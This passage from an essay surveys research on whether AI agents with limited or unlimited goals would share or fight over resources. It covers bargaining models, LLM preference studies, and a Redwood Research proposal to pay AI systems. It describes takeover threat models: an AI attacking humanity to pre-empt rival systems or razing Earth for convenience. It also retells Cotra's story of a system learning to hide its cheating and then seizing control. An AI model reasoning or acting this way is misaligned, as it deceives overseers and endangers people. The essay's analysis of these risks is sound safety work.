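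The failures often began after dozens of sensible steps, so the models seem to have understood the rules. It is less clear how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose inspected the runs by hand and did not report overall failure rates. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The instructions supplied the targets, so the games tested how well a model could stick to somebody else's limited goal, not whether it had an unlimited goal of its own.

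An agent can also go wrong by satisfying its appetite too easily. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, small neural networks (not language models) learned to solve a puzzle with a locked door in 71 of 80 training runs. When they also had a button that reset their simulated needs, they learned to solve it in only 2 of 80, although solving it would have earned them about twice as much reward. The reward was capped, so they couldn't get endless relief and didn't seek it, but they still failed to learn the task that the reward was supposed to help with.

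### How language models value growing amounts

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) ran a close parallel to the bird survey on language models. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They tested nine models trained to follow instructions and simulated 30 participants with each. Results for a tenth model, trained only to continue text, came from an earlier set of data.

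When a model rated each sum of money in a separate conversation, the amount made surprisingly little difference. Across the nine models, ratings grew as the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. Winning ten times as much raises the rating by about 2% at the lowest power and makes it about 2.3 times as high at the highest. The curve for the lowest power is about as flat as the one for the birds.

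Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one conversation. The power then rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so winning ten times as much made the rating seven to ten times as high. When the models rated sums one at a time but could see their earlier answers, the result was in between. Marks and Vollberg note that people's judgements also become more proportional when they can compare the options. The people in the bird survey might therefore have offered much more for 200,000 birds if they had seen all three numbers.

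A flat set of ratings may therefore show only that a model had nothing to compare each sum with, so it doesn't show that the model would be content with a small sum. When the models chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time if its average payout was higher, and at most 10% of the time if it was lower. The ratings did not reliably explain these choices better than the sums of money did. But with no more than £12 at stake, even an agent for which the value of extra money tapers strongly could look as if it valued money in proportion to the amount. Forethought's examples showed the same for larger sums.

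A model's concern for amounts can also depend on how it receives the information. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models dilemmas in which they could sacrifice some people to save others. When the dilemma was in words, models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o mini became more willing to do so as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost increased. When it was in a picture, the ratio made almost no difference, although a Gemini model was more consistent. The experiment treated sacrificing one person to save two the same as sacrificing two to save four, so it provides little evidence about whether models care more when more lives are at stake overall.

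All these studies asked models to rate or choose outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would also work harder for outcomes they preferred. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Their choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94% of the rest.

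Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay, a translation or a summary of a grant proposal. They told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was for. Over 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, a margin that chance could explain.

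The models were able to write better, since their work won about 77% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. A promised outcome could also affect quality. When success would pay for something harmful, the models' work won only about 40% of the time against work done with no sponsor. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, and even an agent with a real final goal might ignore an offer it doubted. But a model that consistently says it would rather save more lives, or gain more money, may have no tendency to work towards either.

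## When agents would fight over the universe and when they would share it

War destroys resources and its outcome is uncertain, so even an agent that wants the whole universe might expect to get more of it by sharing than by fighting. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that whether an AI system attacks humanity depends mainly on what it expects from cooperation compared with conflict. A system that might win but can't be confident of it is therefore less threatening than a very powerful one, both because it is less likely to succeed and because this gives it less reason to try.

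### Two bargains

Suppose two insatiable agents have even chances of winning a war over all the resources within reach, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. Suppose also that the war would destroy a tenth of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. Each agent expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the original total from a war and would get 0.5 from an equal split, so both prefer the split. They would also prefer any other division that left each of them with more than 0.45.

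The risk of losing everything does not deter these agents. An agent whose utility is exactly proportional to its resources is indifferent between keeping what it has and betting it all on an even chance of double or nothing. If war destroyed nothing, each agent would expect 0.5 from fighting, the same as from the split. They prefer peace only because war would destroy a tenth of the resources.

An agent whose utility tapers is easier to make peace with. Suppose a tapering agent with V = 1 − e^(−r) must divide six units with an equally strong rival. Even if war destroyed nothing, an even chance of winning all six would be worth only about 0.499 to the agent, while three units for certain would be worth 0.950. It would accept any share above about 0.69 units, so a rival that knew this could leave it with little more than that.

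The second bargain is between an insatiable agent that would win a war 99% of the time and a satiable rival that needs only a thousandth of the resources. The stronger agent expects 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 from a war. If it gives the rival its thousandth, it keeps 0.999. The rival gets everything it wants from the deal, but would have only a 1% chance of getting it by fighting. Both prefer the deal by a wide margin, even though one of them wants the whole universe.

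This result depends on war being risky or destructive for the stronger agent:

| Chance that the stronger agent wins | Share of resources that war destroys | What it expects from war | What it keeps under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| 99% | None | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 99.95% | 0.01% | 0.9994 | 0.999 |
| 100% | 0.05% | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

In the last two rows, the stronger agent does better by fighting than by giving up the thousandth that its rival needs. When victory is certain, this happens if war would destroy less than that thousandth. A smaller share might still work. In the last row, the stronger agent would lose 0.0005 by going to war, so it would gain by handing over 0.0004 instead. A rival could accept this if it valued a partial share, but not if it needed the full thousandth to survive.

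A weak agent could improve its position by making a strong agent use more resources to defeat it. A post on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems (2009), suggests that agents might make their own structure and behaviour so complicated that competitors have to waste resources working it out. If some problems are much harder to solve than to pose, as most computer scientists believe, a weak agent could make a strong one waste a lot of resources while using few of its own. The post calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and presents it as a reason for peaceful coexistence. But a strong agent doesn't always have to understand a weak one to defeat it.

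Some satiable agents are also hard to satisfy with a share of the universe. The agent that wants no suffering anywhere gains little from controlling half the universe if there is suffering in the other half, so it would want its rival to promise not to cause any. A paperclip maximiser might readily agree, since it doesn't care about suffering and could probably avoid causing it without losing many paperclips. But the promise would have to hold everywhere and forever, which makes it hard to check.

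Some insatiable agents have no reason to fight each other. Two benefactors, for example, want the same thing, so neither would lose by its own standards if the other held more of the universe.

### Why agents might miss a good bargain

Wars are puzzling if both sides usually do better with a deal. The political scientist James Fearon examined this puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two people can agree how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. With even chances of winning, fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon concludes that even if both sides expected to gain from a war, explaining it requires showing why they didn't find a settlement they both preferred.

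One explanation is that each side has information the other lacks. If each person in the example is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational agents can disagree about who is likely to win only if they have different information.

An agent may also risk a war because it doesn't know how strong its rival is. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of winning, or weak, with a 10% chance. War again destroys a tenth of everything, so a strong rival expects 0.45 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.09. The agent could offer slightly more than 0.45, which either rival would accept, and keep about 0.55. Or it could offer slightly more than 0.09. A weak rival would accept this and leave the agent with about 0.91, while a strong one would fight and leave it with an expected 0.45.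 The low offer therefore gives the agent 0.68 on average, which is more than 0.55, so it makes that offer and accepts a 50% chance of war.

A strong rival would like to prevent this by announcing its strength. But a weak rival would make the same announcement, so the agent would learn nothing from it. Convincing evidence might also reveal how the rival could win. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its own army had improved. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere claims about these advantages, and that explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

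Agents can even have reason to fight over something they don't want. Fearon suggests that small states sometimes fight losing wars to get a reputation for being hard to subdue. Similarly, an eater whose neighbours are thieves might give up several meals to defend a crumb, and an observer could easily mistake this for greed.

### Promises that agents can't keep

Two agents that know everything about each other can still fail to make peace if neither can commit to the terms. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

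In the first bargain, an equal split was worth 0.5 to each agent. If whichever agent attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and no division can give both agents that much. A first attacker needs only about a 56% chance of winning to upset the equal split. Fearon doubts that many wars have started for this reason alone. European leaders in July 1914 thought that attacking first was a great advantage, but he doesn't find even them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever the terms of peace. He thinks the advantage of attacking first mostly makes other problems worse, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

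A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose two agents have even chances today, but one will soon be strong enough to win 99% of the time. It could promise its rival half the universe forever. But after the shift, the rival would expect only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 from a war, and the stronger agent would have no reason to keep giving it much more than that. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still expects 0.45. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. The rising agent could prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength, if it had a reliable way to do so.

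Having a small goal sometimes protects the weaker agent here. If an eater needs a whole thousandth and has no use for less, it can safely wait, because the stronger agent will later hand over the thousandth rather than lose far more in a war. But if the eater gets some benefit from any amount, the stronger agent can offer it a small fraction of what it needs, since the eater's only alternative is a 1% chance of victory. That eater has a reason to fight early, even though it wants so little. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to rivalry over AI, where power might shift quickly, and attributes most of the risk to commitment problems.

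Artificial agents might be able to make commitments that states can't. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a generally capable AI system might change its own utility function to get better at cooperating, bargaining, promising and threatening. For this to work, other agents would have to be able to observe at least part of that function. A rising agent could, for example, give itself a lasting desire for its rival to keep half the universe, and an agent that frightened its neighbours could make itself satiable. But an agent could also make itself want to fight whenever it received less than 0.9 of the universe. If two agents each did this without knowing that the other was doing the same, war would be certain.

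Fearon is less convinced by a further explanation, that some prizes can't be divided. Two princes can't both sit on the same throne, for example, but he points out that rivals can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem.

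The rival that needs a whole thousandth illustrates Powell's point. Suppose the stronger agent is certain to win a war, but the war would destroy 0.0005 of the universe. Both agents would do better with a lottery that gave the rival a 40% chance of getting its thousandth. The stronger agent would give up 0.0004 on average, which is less than it would lose in a war, and the rival would have no chance in a war. But if the rival won the lottery, the stronger agent would lose 0.001 by honoring the result and only 0.0005 by fighting, so it would fight. The rival therefore has no reason to trust the lottery.

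This assumes that the agents are rational and count the damage of war as a loss. *The puzzle of war* also lists irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences as causes of war. An agent that enjoyed fighting for its own sake might prefer war to any settlement, however little territory it wanted.

### Harm from an agent that has enough

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome for humanity would probably be grim even if an AI system's goals were fully satiable. They don't think a satiable agent would be an ideal neighbour, even though it has nothing to gain once it is satisfied.

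They point out that such an agent might still need a great deal. If it wanted a whole galaxy, people would compete with it for the one they live in. There are many other galaxies, so two agents that need one each have little reason to fight, but only if the agent can reach another galaxy without much more trouble. The galaxy it starts in will always be the most convenient.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a satisfied agent might see people as a threat, even if people wanted none of its resources. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might compete with the first. This resembles Fearon's problem of shifting power, because nobody could credibly promise that no laboratory would ever try to build another.

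Whether the agent would attack people depends on how much of the future it cares about. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that people build a rival that destroys everything the agent values. The agent could remove this danger by attacking, but the attack has a 2% chance of failing and ruining the agent. If it cares only about the next two centuries, the risk is 1.99% if it leaves people alone and 2% if it attacks, so it doesn't attack. If it cares about the next three centuries, the risk from leaving people alone rises to 2.97%, so it attacks.

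The agent could instead watch the laboratories or control the supply of computer chips, and either might reduce the danger more safely than a war. People would lose some of their freedom but keep their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a very capable agent's attack might have much less than a 2% chance of failing, in which case the agent would gain less from the gentler methods.

Their remaining reason is that even an agent that needed only a few solar systems would start on Earth. The simplest way to get those solar systems might be to use up the Earth's resources and leave it uninhabitable. Leaving people alone would take the agent some extra effort, though not much, and if it didn't care about people at all, it might not bother.

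Sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a tiny share of what such an agent could eventually have. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent could take nearly all the rest without dimming the sunlight that reaches people. But the agent starts with only the Earth, and working around eight billion people might slow it down considerably. An insatiable agent would lose something from every delay, while a patient agent that would be satisfied with a few solar systems loses almost nothing by arriving a century later. For the patient agent, the slightest concern for people, or the slightest risk that they could fight back, might be reason enough to be careful. An agent with neither reason could destroy the Earth simply because it was convenient.

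### Paying for peace

Developers could try to ensure that an AI system does better by cooperating. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the Redwood Research proposal, explores how. It focuses on preferences that nobody intended but that are easy to satisfy, such as a system's desire for a high score on its current task.

The proposal compares these preferences to hunger. Good people get hungry, but almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies usually make sure their members can get food honestly. If developers deny an AI system something that it badly wants and that they could easily provide, they give the system a reason to use deception to get it.

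The proposal illustrates how this could go wrong with a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers catch a system cheating for reward and penalise it. It learns from the penalties to cheat in ways that are harder to notice, and after many rounds the developers no longer see any cheating. Eventually the system takes control to secure its reward. If the developers had given it a high reward for every task in which they didn't catch it undermining them, it would have had much less to gain by taking control.

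To decide what to give the system, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed outcome, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. They would adjust the guaranteed outcome until the system was roughly indifferent between the two. During ordinary use, they would provide that outcome whenever they hadn't caught the system undermining their control.

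A system whose unintended preferences were all of this kind would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it were certain they would, it would need a chance of more than 99%. If it were only 80% confident, any chance above 79.2% would be enough. Fearon's commitment problem also applies to the developers, because the system might expect them to stop paying once they no longer needed its trust.

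The author thinks payment is most likely to help when a system mostly wants to be useful and can't yet overpower its developers, but does sloppy work because it wants high scores. A hungry dog obeys its trainer as long as obedience is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog and a bag of food has spilled nearby, hunger makes it less obedient. Developers are often in that trainer's position, because much of the research they want from AI systems is hard for them to check. A system that already had its reward might concentrate on doing the research well.

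How far a preference extends in space and time affects whether developers can satisfy it. They can give a system a high score today, but they have little control over events far away or in the distant future. A system that cared about those events might accept a better offer from somebody else, or doubt that the developers could keep their promises. The developers also couldn't easily satisfy a system that wanted scores that bring lasting power.

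As mentioned earlier, the main drawback the author concedes is that a system's more ambitious goals might take over. If its preferences were 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, payment would leave it acting almost entirely on the 10%. Similarly, people who oppose their rulers have more time to organise a rebellion when they don't have to struggle for food. The 90% would still make the system more cautious than one with only ambitious goals, because it would lose its payments if the developers caught it.

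A satisfied system might also stop trying. Wanting a reward may be what keeps it working after a program it is writing has failed a test for the tenth time. Further training could make it work harder, but the author worries that this might also make it harder to satisfy. If so, developers would have to choose between a content system and a persistent one, which is close to what MIRI predicts.

It is also hard to find out what a system wants. In two trials, the author described the scheme to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a choice of payments. Both times, the model said it had no hidden preferences of this kind. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for good work, and in the other it declined to choose. It may have had nothing to reveal, or it may have expected people to disapprove of what it wanted, and two trials aren't enough to determine which.

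### Whether expanders would win in the end

Even if most agents were content, the few that weren't might eventually hold nearly everything. Suppose 999 agents each have a thousandth of the resources in use and want no more. One other agent has the last thousandth and keeps doubling its holdings by settling empty space. After ten doublings it has slightly more than all the others combined, and after twenty it has over 99.9% of the total. Some AI researchers make a similar Darwinian argument that competition will tend to favour agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for anyone else.

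The 999 haven't lost anything by their own standards, provided the expanding agent leaves them alone. An eater with a full larder has no reason to mind who owns the rest of the universe, unless the expander decides to take the larder too. A benefactor would mind even if it were left alone, because it could have filled that space with happy people.

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith separates two problems with this kind of competition that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, such as a rush to settle the universe that burns much of it on the way. Everyone would prefer to go more slowly, so they all have a reason to agree to do so, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make such agreements easier. The second, harder problem is that some values might give an agent an advantage that no agreement would remove.

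The optimistic view is that good values bring no such disadvantage, which Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. A benefactor can do whatever a paperclip maximiser does, gathering resources just as ruthlessly, until the end, when it makes people happy instead of making paperclips. An eater could copy the maximiser too, but it has no reason to until it feels threatened, and by then the maximiser may have a thousand times its resources.

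Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would regard the burned metal as waste, but the locust-like agent wouldn't, so no deal to slow down would appeal to it. Fearon's argument for bargains fails here because it relies on both sides wanting to avoid the destruction.

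A 1% advantage in speed could be decisive. If two agents left the same planet at close to the speed of light, the faster one would reach a galaxy a million light years away about 10,000 years earlier. If the first to arrive could hold a galaxy, the slower agent would find every galaxy taken. The advantage would shrink if both agents could get very close to the speed of light.

Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he could pick any value system he liked, and the competitors that actually arise might never include this one. But he suggests a more gradual process, in which an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake gains a slight advantage, and selection pushes further in the same direction. This process requires goals to vary, so it would not happen if an agent had no rivals and copied its goal exactly into all its successors. Carlsmith thinks the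 best futures would require strict limits on competition from locust-like agents, although he worries that whoever enforced the limits could become tyrannical or stop all progress.

### How easy it is to defend a star

Whether agents would fight over the universe or share it depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack in space. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that it is, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence is easier at about 80% and infers that leaving locust-like agents unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value.

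Imperfect defences can protect a content agent from a paperclip maximiser. Suppose an eater spends part of its thousandth of the universe on defences, and the maximiser would have to use up two thousandths to overcome them. The maximiser has more than enough resources to attack, but it would lose more than it gained, so it has no reason to. An agent that enjoyed building and using weapons might attack anyway. Against that agent, the eater would need defences that could withstand nearly everything else in the universe, so each unit of defence might have to hold off about a thousand units of attack.

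The same commenter raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, a strong position at home would protect nobody. Even an eater that cared only about its own stomach would then have a reason to want somebody to police distant galaxies.

### Neighbours who got there first

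Other civilisations may already have claimed much of what an agent from Earth could otherwise reach, though discussions of who would win control of the universe often assume that it is empty. Critics of Bostrom argue that the universe is so old and large that humans are very unlikely to be the first to develop space travel or superintelligence.

Carlsmith's current guess is that nobody else is within reach, though he says he could be wrong. He thinks the simplest explanation for why we haven't seen any aliens is that life is very rare and the universe is very big.

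If the critics are right, an agent from Earth has less to gain, but this doesn't by itself make it more peaceful. Suppose aliens already hold half the universe and would stay out of any war over the other half. Two evenly matched agents would each expect 0.225 from fighting and 0.25 from an equal split, so the split is better by the same proportion as before. A satiable rival could be in more danger, because its need would be a larger share of what was left. If aliens held nine-tenths of the universe, a need for a thousandth of the whole would be a hundredth of the remainder. An agent certain of victory would then fight if war destroyed less than a hundredth of the remaining resources.

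Aliens who took an interest would change the incentives more. They might punish an agent that attacked its neighbours, or attack a civilisation that looked weak. A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that if those aliens were fully grown power-maximisers, the civilisation would either lose or end up in a wasteful arms race.
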